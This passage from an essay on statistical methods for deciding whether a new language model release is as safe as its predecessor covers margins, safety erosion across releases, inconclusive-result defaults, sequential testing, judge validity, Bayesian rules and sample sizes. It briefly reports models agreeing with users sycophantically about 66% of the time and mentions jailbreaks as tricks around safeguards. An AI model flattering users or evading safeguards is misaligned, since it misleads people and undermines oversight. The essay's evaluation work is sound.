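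For a language model, the equivalent of the placebo is the reference model without its safeguards. Suppose that version responds unsafely to 43% of the prompts, against 3% with safeguards, and the cautious estimate of the benefit is 38 pp. Allowing a loss of half that benefit, 19 pp, means a candidate with an unsafe rate of 20% might pass, which would be unacceptable. The EMA notes in its draft that a large benefit does not make a large loss acceptable, and that a fraction of the benefit has no clinical meaning until someone explains how losing it would affect patients.

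When safeguards have little effect, the method is more useful as an upper limit on the margin. If a filter lowers the unsafe rate from 4.5% to 3%, and the cautious estimate of its benefit is only 0.8 percentage points, then a margin of 1 percentage point is too wide, because a candidate could pass even after losing that entire 0.8-point benefit.

Drug researchers using this method have to assume that the older drug still works as well as it did in past trials, because giving a placebo to seriously ill patients would usually be unethical. A developer can avoid that assumption by running the unprotected model on the same prompts in the same week. This is worth doing because attackers learn to get round safeguards, so last year's estimate of how well they work may be out of date.

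### The noise of the judge

Some researchers base the margin on the precision of their measurements. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points for accuracy because a paired comparison in its setting cannot detect a smaller difference. *Ultra-low dose of rituximab in rheumatoid arthritis*, a trial protocol, sets its margin at 0.6 points on a disease score, the score's measurement error. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* considers a margin based on a known noise floor more defensible than a round number.

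Basing the margin on measurement noise is more defensible than choosing an arbitrary number, but noise determines what a test can detect, and a difference too small to detect may still hurt people. Taken literally, this approach would also allow a wider margin when the judge is less reliable. It also treats the error in one measurement as if it were the error in an average. Random errors largely cancel over thousands of responses, but a consistent bias does not.

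Setting the margin wide enough to cover disagreement between judges gives absurd results when they disagree badly. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, altered the internal activity of language models to make them propose fewer harmful actions. In an audit of one model, two judges disagreed on 59% of the 952 responses that an automatic check had passed on to them. The alteration lowered the unsafe rate by 12 percentage points according to one judge's scores and by 39 points according to the other's. Covering that gap would take a margin of 26 points. If the judge is too noisy to measure the smallest difference that matters, the developer needs a better judge.

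### Asking the people affected

Each of these calculations depends on a judgement that can't itself be calculated, such as the decision that 600 extra incidents are tolerable. The EMA's draft recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, especially where evidence is sparse. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* suggests combining expert opinion with observed data through Bayesian methods, which update a prior estimate as data arrive. For a language model, the people to consult include those whom unsafe responses would harm, many of whom may never use the product. They will probably find counts easier to judge than percentages, so they could be asked whether 40 failures per 1,000 harmful requests would be acceptable if the present model fails on 30.

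Consulting people about how large a difference matters is hardest when their answers are far apart. If the product team would accept a difference of 2 percentage points and a group of fraud investigators would accept only 0.2, neither group has argued for the average of 1.1. The plan should name the person who decides and record the reasons, and there is a good case for giving more weight to the people who would bear the harm. For catastrophic harms, a survey will mostly show that people disagree.

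### Erosion over successive releases

A margin that is sensible for one release can allow a dangerous decline in safety over several. Suppose the reference has an unsafe rate of 3% and each release may be up to 1 percentage point worse than the last. After five releases the rate could approach 8%, even though every candidate met the standard. Medical researchers call this problem biocreep. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparison for the next generation of trials, and the effect of treatment declines over time.

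A loss of the full 5 pp is unlikely if the tests are sound, because a candidate that is worse by the whole margin passes only 5% of the time. A series of smaller losses is the greater danger. Suppose five successive candidates are each 0.5 pp worse than the one before, and each test uses 20,000 prompts and a 1 pp margin, with disagreement on 4.5% of prompts. Each candidate has about a 95% chance of passing, and the chance that all five pass is about 79%. If they do, the unsafe rate rises from 3% to 5.5%. Larger tests don't prevent this, because each loss is smaller than the margin.

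Poor measurement adds to the problem. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants cross over to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. An inattentive judge makes two models look more alike in much the same way. There is some evidence that this kind of decline occurs in medicine. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concludes that margins do not protect treatment effects on average.

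*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, proposes tying margins at least partly to the original placebo-controlled trials of the reference drug. For language models, the developer can compare every candidate with one *fixed reference model*, so that the margin limits the total loss over all releases. The reference has to remain available, because outside testers can't run a model the developer has withdrawn. It also needs updating when safety improves. If the third release cuts the unsafe rate to 1%, a fourth could lose the whole gain and still match the original reference's 3%, so it makes sense to move the reference to the safest release so far.

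The alternative is an *absolute ceiling*, such as an unsafe rate of 4%, which no candidate may exceed regardless of how its predecessor performed. The candidate in the running example has an observed rate of 3.5%, but the upper end of its 90% interval is about 4.2%, so the developer could not yet claim that it is below the ceiling. A ceiling is meaningful only for a particular kind of prompt, because new attacks can push every model above 4% and old prompts that have leaked into training data can make every model look safe. A plan that uses both a fixed reference and a ceiling is harder to weaken over time than one that uses either alone.

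### Margins chosen before and after the results

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether safety scores change when developers wrap a model in software that, for example, splits up its task or has it criticise its own answers. The registered margin was ±2 percentage points, which Gringras describes as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. Gringras also reports results at 1, 3 and 5 points, and acknowledges that 2 points means different things at different starting rates. On a test of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks, the unwrapped models failed about 66% of the time, so 2 points was a relative change of only 3%. The margin is justified only briefly and rests on one researcher's judgement, but readers can be confident that the results did not influence it.

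The PRISM study shows what happens without such a commitment. Bonás and colleagues wanted to know whether their alteration worked equally well when they designed it using the behaviour of a compressed copy instead of the model's own. After they had seen the outcomes, a reviewer suggested a margin of ±7 pp. They calculated a 98% interval for each of five comparisons, and all five fell within the margin. The same intervals give different answers at other margins:

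| Margin | Comparisons within it |
|---|---|
| ±2 pp | 1 of 5 |
| ±4 pp | 3 of 5 |
| ±5 pp | 4 of 5 |
| ±7 pp | 5 of 5 |

The interval that extends furthest from zero reaches −5.47 pp, so any margin above 5.47 pp succeeds in all five cases. Nothing suggests that the reviewer picked 7 pp to get this result, but readers cannot rule it out. Bonás and colleagues properly label the analysis exploratory and say that nobody had independently established 7 pp as negligible.

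A developer who chooses the margin after seeing the results can always meet it by setting it just above the upper end of the confidence interval. In the running example, the 90% interval ends at 1.28 pp, so the developer could choose a margin of 1.3 pp and declare non-inferiority. If the interval had ended at 6 pp, a margin of 6.1 pp would have worked. Because this procedure succeeds whatever the data are, the result is no evidence about the candidate. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) cites a related criticism by Ng that researchers who set the margin at the edge of their interval have only an even chance of meeting it again if they repeat the identical study.

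Koobs and Koning consider fixed margins hard to justify and think researchers should report the edge of the confidence interval instead of testing against them. A researcher who fixed the confidence level at 95% beforehand can validly report, for example, that "the candidate is less than 1.28 percentage points worse" at that level. Readers can then compare this bound with the difference they are willing to tolerate, whether that is 2 points or 0.5. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports its results this way and calls the figures "exclusion bounds" to distinguish them from claims of equivalence. It treats a result as inconclusive when the bound is wider than any defensible margin.

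Reporting the bound is good practice and takes no extra work, but it is not enough for a release. Someone still has to decide whether 1.28 pp is acceptable, and a person who wants to release the model will find it easier to say yes after seeing the number. A developer can also register the margin, then report both the bound and the range of margins over which the verdict holds. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* reports this range for its margin of 3 points, and its verdicts stay the same from 2.6 to 3.1. In the running example, the verdict changes at 1.28 pp, so a committee that had registered 1 pp would know that it had to raise its margin by 0.28 pp to accept the candidate.

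## Decision rules that allow an inconclusive result

With a margin of 1 pp, the results in the running example don't establish whether the candidate is acceptable or unacceptable. If the plan allows only a pass or a fail, someone has to choose between them after seeing the data. The developer can avoid this by listing every possible result beforehand, with a verdict and an action for each.

### Six possible results

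Let L and U be the lower and upper ends of the confidence interval for the difference, and m the margin. The interval can lie in six positions relative to zero and m:

| Position of the interval | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|
| U < 0 | Safer | Release |
| L ≤ 0 ≤ U < m | Acceptable, no difference shown | Release |
| 0 < L and U < m | Worse, but within the margin | Release and report the loss |
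| L ≤ 0 and U ≥ m | Inconclusive | Registered default |
| 0 < L ≤ m ≤ U | Worse, but inconclusive about the margin | Registered default, probably a stricter one |
| L > m | Worse beyond the margin | Keep the reference |

The table assumes a 90% interval, which is −0.28 to 1.28 pp in the running example. With a margin of 1 pp, the interval contains both zero and the margin, so the result is inconclusive. With a margin of 2 pp, the interval contains zero but is entirely below the margin, so the candidate is acceptable, though the test hasn't shown whether it is better or worse than the reference.

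Medical journals use a similar chart from the CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials. *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations* (Aberegg, Hersh and Samore, 2017) applied it to 182 non-inferiority comparisons from five leading journals. The new treatment was superior in 28, non-inferior in 116 and inferior in 4. The other 34, nearly one in five, were inconclusive despite the size and expense of the trials.

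*Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a separate verdict, "no difference detected", when an interval contains zero and doesn't establish superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence. That label is accurate, but "inconclusive" is better because it is harder to misread as "equally safe".

### Statistically worse and still acceptable

In the 20,000-prompt version of the running example, the verdict is "worse, but within the margin". The interval runs from 0.25 to 0.75 pp, which is strong evidence both that the candidate is less safe and that the loss is under 1 pp. The candidate passes because the developer decided in advance to tolerate a loss of that size. But the release note should give the interval and say plainly that safety has fallen, because "non-inferior" would hide the loss, and small losses add up over successive releases.

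Aberegg and colleagues think the medical chart's labels hide too much evidence that a new treatment is worse. The new treatment was significantly worse in 18 of the 182 comparisons, yet under the chart three of these results count as non-inferior and 15 as inconclusive. In the most extreme case, antibiotics for appendicitis failed 27 pp more often than surgery, but the result was inconclusive because the interval began at about 21 pp, below the 24 pp margin. They suggest either calling a treatment superior whenever it is significantly better, however small the difference, or using equivalence tests.

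Under the first suggestion, a large enough test could block a candidate model's release over a difference of only a tenth of a percentage point. Reporting the direction and size of a difference separately answers most of the objection, so the table above has separate rows for candidates known to be worse. A developer who knows that the candidate is worse, but not by how much, has less reason to give it the benefit of the doubt.

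Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, likewise distinguished detecting an effect from showing that it is large enough to matter. Moon tested whether twelve versions of small open language models follow a stated threshold for how sure they must be before answering. One measure ran from 0, for a model that ignores the threshold, to 1, for a model that follows it exactly. Moon decided in advance that an estimate of at least 0.30 would be a "clear yes", an upper confidence limit below 0.10 a "clear no", and anything else "in between". The estimate was 0.037, with an interval from 0.034 to 0.039, so the result was a "clear no" even though the effect was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

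Another of Moon's results shows why a decision rule should use the interval and not the point estimate. The estimate was 0.068, above the measure's "clear yes" line of 0.05, but the interval began at 0.012. Before grading the responses, Moon had added a stricter rule that required the whole interval to be above the line, so the result was "in between". In the running example, a rule based on the point estimate would approve the candidate at a margin of 1 pp, because the estimate is 0.5 pp.

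### What to do when the result is inconclusive

If the plan names no action for an inconclusive result, the developer will usually release. By the time the results arrive there is a launch date, and "we found no evidence that it is less safe" sounds like a reason to go ahead. The choice of default makes an enormous difference. With 2,000 prompts, a margin of 1 pp and disagreement on 4.5% of prompts, the chances of release are:

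| True difference | If "inconclusive" means keep the reference | If "inconclusive" means release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | Over 99% |
| 1 pp | 5% | 95% |
| 2 pp | Under 0.1% | 32% |

Releasing by default after an inconclusive result reverses the burden of proof that the non-inferiority test was meant to set. It also again rewards weak testing. A developer who used only 200 prompts and followed this default would have a more than 80% chance of releasing the candidate that is 2 percentage points worse.

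Keeping the reference model is the right default when the harm would be severe or irreversible. The main drawback is delay, which the developer can reduce by running a larger test. This default assumes that the reference model is tolerable. If attackers have just found a reliable way around its safeguards, keeping it in service is not cautious, so the developer should state in the plan who may override the default and on what evidence.

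A limited release suits moderate harms that the developer can notice and stop. In the earlier example of 60,000 harmful requests a year, a difference at the upper end of the interval (1.28 pp) would mean about 770 extra unsafe responses. Sending the candidate 5% of the traffic would reduce that to about 40, and the developer would still learn how it handles real requests. But the plan needs a date to end the limited release unless new evidence supports extending it. Otherwise, it will probably grow into a full release without anyone deciding that it should. For help with weapons, limiting the traffic isn't much protection, because one response might be enough to do terrible damage.

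When a harm is as mild as an occasional rude answer, a developer who would be comfortable releasing the model after an inconclusive result probably thinks the margin is too narrow, and it would be more honest to register a wider one.

Collecting more data is reasonable at almost any stakes, but it only postpones the decision. The plan still needs a maximum number of prompts and a default decision if the result is inconclusive at that maximum. Stating beforehand that an unclear result is worth reporting also helps. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) registered a clause saying that if one of its comparisons showed no ordering, the result would be publishable and "must not be tortured".

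### Adding data without inflating the error

Suppose the developer keeps adding 2,000 prompts and retesting until the candidate passes. Each test has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a candidate that is worse by exactly the margin, so the overall chance of a false approval grows with each retest. Testing at five equally spaced points gives a false positive rate of about 14% for two-sided tests at the 5% level, and about 13% for one-sided non-inferiority tests at 5%. If the developer continues indefinitely, a false approval is certain to occur eventually.

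Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary confidence interval keeps its guarantee only if the sample size is fixed in advance. Stopping early because the results look good breaks that guarantee. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that evaluators who pay for each query routinely stop early because of budget limits, interim results or a provider withdrawing the model. Stopping because the money ran out doesn't affect the guarantee if it is unrelated to the results, but outsiders can rarely check that.

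*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) tells evaluators to register one main budget or else correct for the extra looks. A *group-sequential* design makes the correction by fixing the looks in advance and using a stricter cut-off at some or all of them, so that the total risk stays at 5%. Pocock's version uses the same cut-off every time. O'Brien and Fleming's is very strict at first and close to the usual level at the end. Here are both for three looks at the running example, with a margin of 1 pp, assuming that the unsafe rates and the share of discordant pairs stay the same:

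| Prompts so far | Non-inferiority test, p | Pocock cut-off | O'Brien–Fleming cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.146 | 0.023 | 0.0015 |
| 4,000 | 0.068 | 0.023 | 0.018 |
| 6,000 | 0.034 | 0.023 | 0.044 |

At 6,000 prompts, the candidate passes under O'Brien and Fleming's cut-offs but is still inconclusive under Pocock's. Both designs are legitimate, so the developer has to name one before the first look. A developer who planned a single look can't switch to one of these designs after an inconclusive result, but can register a new test on new prompts. The plan should limit the number of such tests, since each has its own 5% risk.

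*Always-valid* methods let the developer look after every prompt. They rest on the *e-value*, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* describes as a gambler's winnings from betting against the null hypothesis, in a game that is fair if the null is true. For a non-inferiority test, the gambler starts with 1 and after each prompt multiplies the total by

1 + λ(m − D)

D is the prompt's score of +1, −1 or 0, as in the derivation of the standard error, and λ is the size of the bet, fixed in advance. If the candidate is worse by m or more, the total doesn't grow on average, and Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to one in twenty. The developer can therefore check the total constantly and approve the candidate as soon as it reaches 20. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) presents Ville's inequality as the remedy for data-dependent stopping.

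With m = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, a prompt on which only the candidate fails multiplies the total by 0.901. One on which only the reference fails multiplies it by 1.101, and agreement multiplies it by 1.001. After the running example's 2,000 prompts the total is

0.901⁵⁰ × 1.101⁴⁰ × 1.001¹⁹¹⁰ ≈ 1.7

If the same rates continued, it would reach 20 after about 11,000 prompts, whereas a single test of fixed size would need about 4,900 to reach the same conclusion. Being able to stop at any time therefore more than doubles the number of prompts needed here. The interval version is a *confidence sequence*, the range of differences that such bets have not yet ruled out. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that these tests are formally equivalent to methods already used in adaptive drug trials. For a single release decision with two or three planned looks,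 a group-sequential design usually needs fewer prompts. Always-valid methods are better when prompts arrive in a continuous stream or nobody can predict when testing will stop.

### When the test itself has failed

A result is inconclusive when the test is sound but provides too little information, and running more prompts will help. If the test is invalid because part of it is broken, more prompts will only give a more precise wrong answer. The plan should therefore set *validity conditions* that researchers check before they look at the difference between the models.

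*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) set a minimum sample in its plan. The study asked whether a language model's internal activity contains information about the options it doesn't choose. Sion trained a *probe*, a small program meant to read this information from the activity. The plan declared the result insufficient if the test yielded fewer than 180 usable pairs of cases, or if the pairs came from fewer than 100 independently generated families of cases. The test yielded 293 pairs from 200 families, so the study had to give a verdict, and Sion couldn't blame a disappointing result on a small sample. The probe was right about both members of a pair 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a simple method that used only the text and the model's answer. The probe had to beat four comparison methods and beat only one, so the verdict was "not met".

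However, even with a large enough sample, the instrument may not work. Sion later found that this type of probe could not reliably read even labels printed in the prompt. For the next experiment, Sion added a *positive control*, an easier task that a working probe should manage. The probe needed to score 80% on it but scored 39.9%, so Sion classed the main result as inconclusive ("invalid" would be clearer, since the probe had failed its control). An improved probe scored 88.6% on the control. It still did little better than chance at finding the unchosen option, scoring 52.1% when guessing would give 50%, but this result was informative because the probe had passed its control. Sion then decided against a confirmatory test, because even 600 families would have given it a power of only about 35%.

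For the running example, a developer might register these conditions:

- At least 1,990 of the 2,000 prompts produce a scorable response from both models.
- No more than five responses from either model are blank, cut off or impossible for the judge to score.
- The judge catches at least 90% of the responses that people have labelled unsafe, for each model separately.
- The test can tell the reference from a model known to be less safe.

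The limits on missing responses are tight because the margin is small. If the candidate had 20 missing responses and all were unsafe, its unsafe rate would rise by 1 pp, which is the entire margin. Such limits are achievable. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), 27 of 129,770 requests to language model judges ended in output that the software couldn't parse, and the worst rate for any judge under any condition was about 0.1%.

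The condition on the judge concerns unsafe responses because, when failures are rare, a judge can agree with people on most responses and still miss every failure. In the running example, a judge that called every response safe would agree with people on about 97% of responses. Agreement among judges isn't enough either. *Agreement Without Alignment* found that clarifying the instructions made language model judges agree more with one another but not with people. A judge's errors can be large. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), an automatic judge scored 56.2% of one group's responses correct, while raters who didn't know which group the responses came from (also language models) scored 5.0% correct.

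The choice of judge may change the verdict, even when the main judge is good. When Moon regraded the responses with a fixed set of text-matching rules, most of the registered decisions stayed the same, but one effect disappeared and another appeared. The main judge, a language model, agreed with carefully checked labels on 97.1% of a random sample of 240 responses, compared with 83.8% for the text-matching rules. The reversals are therefore weak evidence that the original decisions were wrong, though Moon treats both comparisons as fragile. A plan for a release should name the main judge and a second one of known quality, and should say what follows if they disagree. If both judges have met the validity conditions, it is sensible to treat the result as inconclusive.

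These conditions are harder to enforce than to write. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) tested whether the layout of a written theory affects the programs that language models build from it. The plan put validity checks first, partly to prevent anyone from deciding, after seeing the numbers, whether a fault was fatal or cosmetic. It also fixed the sentence that each outcome would allow Panossian to write. In the second stage, one of 13 validity checks failed because three runs had timed out and needed repeating. Panossian argued that the timeouts had not affected the data and counted the stage as valid. The argument is convincing, and the result was negative, so the leniency didn't rescue a favoured hypothesis. But the plan was meant to rule out this kind of decision.

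*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) followed its plan more strictly. Under the plan, any recorded deviation would reduce every claim to "descriptive only", and after one deviation the paper gave no verdict on that study. This is admirable, but such a severe rule may tempt people not to record small deviations. A better plan would separate faults that invalidate the test, such as a judge missing too many unsafe responses, from faults that the developer only has to report, such as a repeated request.

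Someone who doesn't know which model is which should check the conditions, whatever the result. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, the researchers reread the raw records whenever a verdict surprised them. This catches some errors but misses those that produce the expected answer. After an invalid test, the reference model stays in service while the developer fixes the fault and starts again with new prompts.

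### Bayesian rules

Bayesian methods begin with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about the difference before seeing the data. The data turn it into a *posterior*, which gives the probability that the candidate is worse by more than the margin. A release committee wants this probability, and many people wrongly think a p-value provides it. With a flat prior, which gives every value equal weight, the running example gives an 85% probability that the difference is below 1 pp and a 99.9% probability that it is below 2 pp.

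A common decision rule uses a *region of practical equivalence*, the range of differences too small to matter. A release check needs only the upper limit of this range, which is the margin. The developer could accept the candidate if there is at least a 95% probability that the difference is below the margin, reject it if there is at least a 95% probability that the difference is above the margin, and otherwise call the result undecided. With a margin of 1 pp, the running example is undecided, so this rule, like the confidence interval, needs a default action.

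A Bayesian rule also needs a registered prior. Suppose the developer initially believes that the difference is probably close to zero, and represents this belief with a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 pp. With this prior, the same data give a 98% probability that the difference is below 1 pp, and the candidate passes. The belief may well be reasonable, but a developer who tried several priors could nearly always find one that let the candidate pass.

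*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes two intensive-care trials that had been classed as negative, but for which Bayesian reanalysis put the probability of benefit at 88–99%. Such a figure is more useful to a committee than "not significant". A release decision, though, depends on the probability that the loss is smaller than the margin. That probability can be low even when the observed loss is small.

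The other Bayesian approach is to choose the action with the lowest *expected loss*, averaged over the posterior. In the running example with a flat prior, the expected difference is 0.5 pp, or 300 extra unsafe responses a year. If the developer thinks the candidate's other advantages are worth 400 such responses, it should release the candidate. But if every extra response beyond the tolerated 600 counts ten times as much, the expected loss rises to the equivalent of about 490, and the developer should keep the reference. This method never returns "inconclusive", because one action nearly always has the lower expected loss, and collecting more data is treated as another action with its own expected loss. The developer still needs to commit to numbers like 400 and ten in advance, because the decision depends on them and they are easy to adjust once the results are in.

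A Bayesian analysis does not automatically allow the developer to keep adding data until the answer is clear, either. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports that Bayes factors, a Bayesian measure of evidence, are unaffected by stopping rules only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses. With a flat prior, requiring a 95% probability that the difference is below the margin is almost the same as running the one-sided 5% test, so a developer who checked the data five times would again approve a candidate whose true difference equals the margin about 13% of the time.

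## Sample size, pairing and rare failures

The developer in the running example chose 2,000 prompts because it was a round number. With that many prompts and a margin of 1 pp, a candidate exactly as safe as the reference would have passed the non-inferiority test only 68% of the time. The developer could have calculated beforehand how many prompts would give such a candidate a fair chance of passing.

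### From the margin to the number of prompts

The candidate passes if the observed difference is at least 1.645 standard errors below the margin. The observed difference varies around the true difference, Δ, and 80% of the time it falls below a point 0.84 standard errors above Δ. For 80% power, the distance from Δ to the margin therefore has to cover both amounts:

m − Δ = (z_α + z_β) × SE

Here z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.84. Putting in the paired standard error, √[(q − Δ²) / n], and solving for n gives

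n = (z_α + z_β)² × (q − Δ²) / (m − Δ)²

If the models disagree on 4.5% of prompts, the margin is 1 percentage point, and the true difference is zero, this comes to 6.18 × 0.045 / 0.0001, or about 2,780 prompts.

An equivalence test needs more prompts because the candidate can fail on either side. When the true difference is zero, both failures are equally likely, so each is allowed only half of the 20% risk. That raises z_β from 0.84 to 1.28 and the requirement to about 3,850 prompts. When the true difference is well away from zero, nearly all the risk is on one side, and 0.84 is again the right value for z_β. Lakens gives the formula for a true difference of zero, and Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, gives formulas for both cases.

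| True difference | Prompts for non-inferiority | Prompts for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 pp (candidate safer) | 1,240 | 11,100 |
| 0 | 2,780 | 3,850 |
| 0.25 pp | 4,950 | 5,030 |
| 0.5 pp | 11,100 | 11,100 |
| 0.75 pp | 44,500 | 44,500 |

The required sample size depends heavily on the assumed true difference between the models, which the developer has to guess. *Through the looking glass*, a primer on non-inferiority trials, notes that researchers usually assume the two treatments are equally good, and that assuming the new one is slightly better makes the required sample much smaller. A developer who believes in the new model will be tempted to assume it is slightly better. But if the candidate is 0.5 pp worse, a test on 2,780 prompts has only about a 34% chance of passing it. It makes sense to choose a sample size based on the largest true loss that the developer would still want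 the test to accept.

Halving the margin to 0.5 pp quadruples the required number of prompts to about 11,100 if the true difference is zero. If the candidate is 0.25 pp worse, halving the margin multiplies the required number by nine.

The sample size calculation also needs an estimate of the discordant share, the proportion of prompts on which only one of the two models is unsafe. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) showed for McNemar's test that power depends on how often the models agree, as well as on the size of the test set and the true difference. A small pilot gives a poor estimate, since 200 prompts would produce about nine discordant pairs, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from 2.1% to 8.4%. It is more useful to plan for the maximum, because the discordant share can't exceed the sum of the two unsafe rates. For rates of 3.0% and 3.5% the maximum is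 6.5%, which would require about 4,020 prompts. The R Documentation page for the sample size function *size.equiv.prop.ps* similarly recommends assuming the lowest plausible correlation between the paired results.

The plan can also allow someone to count the discordant pairs partway through and adjust the number of prompts. If that person learns only the total, not which model failed more often, the adjustment should have little effect on the error rate.

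### What compressed models show about pairing

Singh provides the largest collection of discordant shares, though for accuracy rather than safety. It covers 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, with public results for each question. The median share of answers that changed from right to wrong or the reverse was 12.0%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 pp. The first figure is about five times the second because most gains and losses cancelled out. Newer compression methods changed about a third as many answers as older ones, but the ratio between the two figures stayed the same.

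Most of these comparisons were too small to be conclusive. With an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points, 69% of comparisons in the older of two archives and 78% in the newer showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference.

Pairing makes the requirement much smaller than it would be for two independent samples. Across all 1,707 comparisons, it reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of 4.2. The table gives Singh's figures for several benchmarks at a 2 pp margin, along with a corrected count:

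| Benchmark | Median discordant share | Singh's count | Count for 80% power | Singh's count without pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 | 7,727 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 2,671 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 | 7,233 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | 720 | 7,617 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 | 7,722 |

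The correction is needed because Singh uses 0.84 for z_β while assuming a true difference of zero. For an equivalence test, Lakens and Shieh would use 1.28. Singh explains in an appendix why the significance level is one-sided, but not why z_β is 0.84. Singh's counts therefore appear to give 80% power for non-inferiority but only about 60% for equivalence, and the equivalence counts should be about 39% higher. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* uses the same shortcut in its equivalence formula. The error doesn't change the relative savings from pairing, because it multiplies the paired and unpaired counts by the same factor.

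The 16 equivalence claims mentioned earlier, which declared no margin, come from Singh's pre-registered audit. Singh excluded a seventeenth because its recorded quotation did not appear in the source. Of the 16, ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a measured result. None came with question-by-question results for the tasks it covered, so outsiders could not run the paired test. Three came with such results for other tasks.

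Five of the 16 reported too little for Singh to assess. Ten of the other 11 had used enough questions for a margin of 2 percentage points. The exception was the paper that introduced the GPTQ compression method, which used 1,838 questions when Singh's formula required 2,010. This result depends on a discordant share that Singh had to estimate from other comparisons. Correcting the formula raises the paper's requirement to about 2,780 questions, but the other ten still used enough at their estimated discordant shares. So most of these claims failed because of inadequate reporting, and few if any because the sample was too small.

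The audit also shows how a vague phrase can weaken a plan. Singh had registered a margin of 2 pp, plus "the claim's own margin when it states one". The first analysis found one undersized test. Singh then reinterpreted the phrase, treating each source's reported loss as its margin. This raised the count to five, and a ruling on one claim later lowered it to four. Singh withdrew this reading because no source had stated a margin, and the count returned to one. Singh disclosed every step, but a single number would have made the plan better.

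In a separate pre-registered experiment, Singh compared GPTQ with another compression method, AWQ, using five random samples of the calibration text both methods need. In five of eight model-benchmark combinations, which method was more accurate depended on the sample. A developer choosing between two finished models can ignore this variation, but anyone claiming that one *method* is safer needs to repeat the whole process of making the models.

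The formula carries over to safety if a judge scores each response as either safe or unsafe, but the counts do not, because a margin of 2 pp is far too wide for many harms and a new model will probably differ from its predecessor more than a compressed copy does from its original. Pairing may also save fewer prompts when failures are rare. In the running example, both models fail on only 20 prompts, and treating their results as independent samples would require about 3,890 prompts instead of 2,780, only 1.4 times as many.

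More prompts also can't fix bad scoring. When Singh rescored one model's answers to 1,000 mathematics questions with a more lenient program for extracting the final answer, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### Ten thousand responses to one hundred prompts

Collecting 100 responses to each of 100 prompts takes less work than writing 10,000 prompts. Suppose a model always responds unsafely to one of the 100 prompts and never to the others. Its unsafe rate is 1%, and the usual formula for 10,000 independent responses gives a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. But the result depends on a single prompt, and another sample of 100 prompts could easily contain none like it, or three, so the correct standard error is 1 percentage point.

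Responses to the same prompt form a *cluster*. The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between clusters. With k responses in each cluster, the variance of the average is larger than the usual formula gives by the *design effect*:

1 + (k − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of responses by this gives the number of independent observations they are worth. For 100 responses to each of 100 prompts:

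| Intra-cluster correlation | Equivalent independent observations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 5,030 |
| 0.1 | 917 |
| 0.3 | 326 |
| 1 | 100 |

Sampling more responses to each prompt soon stops helping. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, even a million per prompt would provide no more information than 333 independent observations.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a standard correction from the social sciences to language model evaluations. For paired comparisons, the clustered standard error is

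SE = (1/n) × √{Σ over clusters [Σ within cluster (D − d)]²}

To calculate the corrected standard error, researchers add up the differences between each score in a cluster and the overall average, square that total, sum the squares over all clusters, take the square root and divide by the total number of scores. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error for a single model's score was about three times the usual one, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,030 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.9.

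Repeated responses are still useful when a model often answers the same prompt differently. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that 198 questions can reliably detect is 13.2 percentage points with one answer per question, 7.5 with ten, and about 6.6 with unlimited answers. Miller advises against reducing the variation by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the responses are. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the differences between questions.

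Rewordings of one request also form a cluster. Suppose the developer writes each harmful request in five ways and the correlation is 0.3. The design effect is 2.2, so the non-inferiority test needs about 6,100 prompts made from 1,220 requests, instead of 2,780 separate requests. This may be worthwhile if experts have to write the requests. But if every request uses the same five *jailbreaks* (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), the test has a sample of only five jailbreaks, so it provides little evidence about others, however many requests there are.

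Using several judges does not increase the number of responses. If three judges each score the 4,000 responses in the running example, they produce 12,000 verdicts, but still on 2,000 prompts. The plan should specify how to combine the verdicts into one score per response, for example by majority vote, and should then use the prompt as the unit of analysis.

### These prompts or prompts like them

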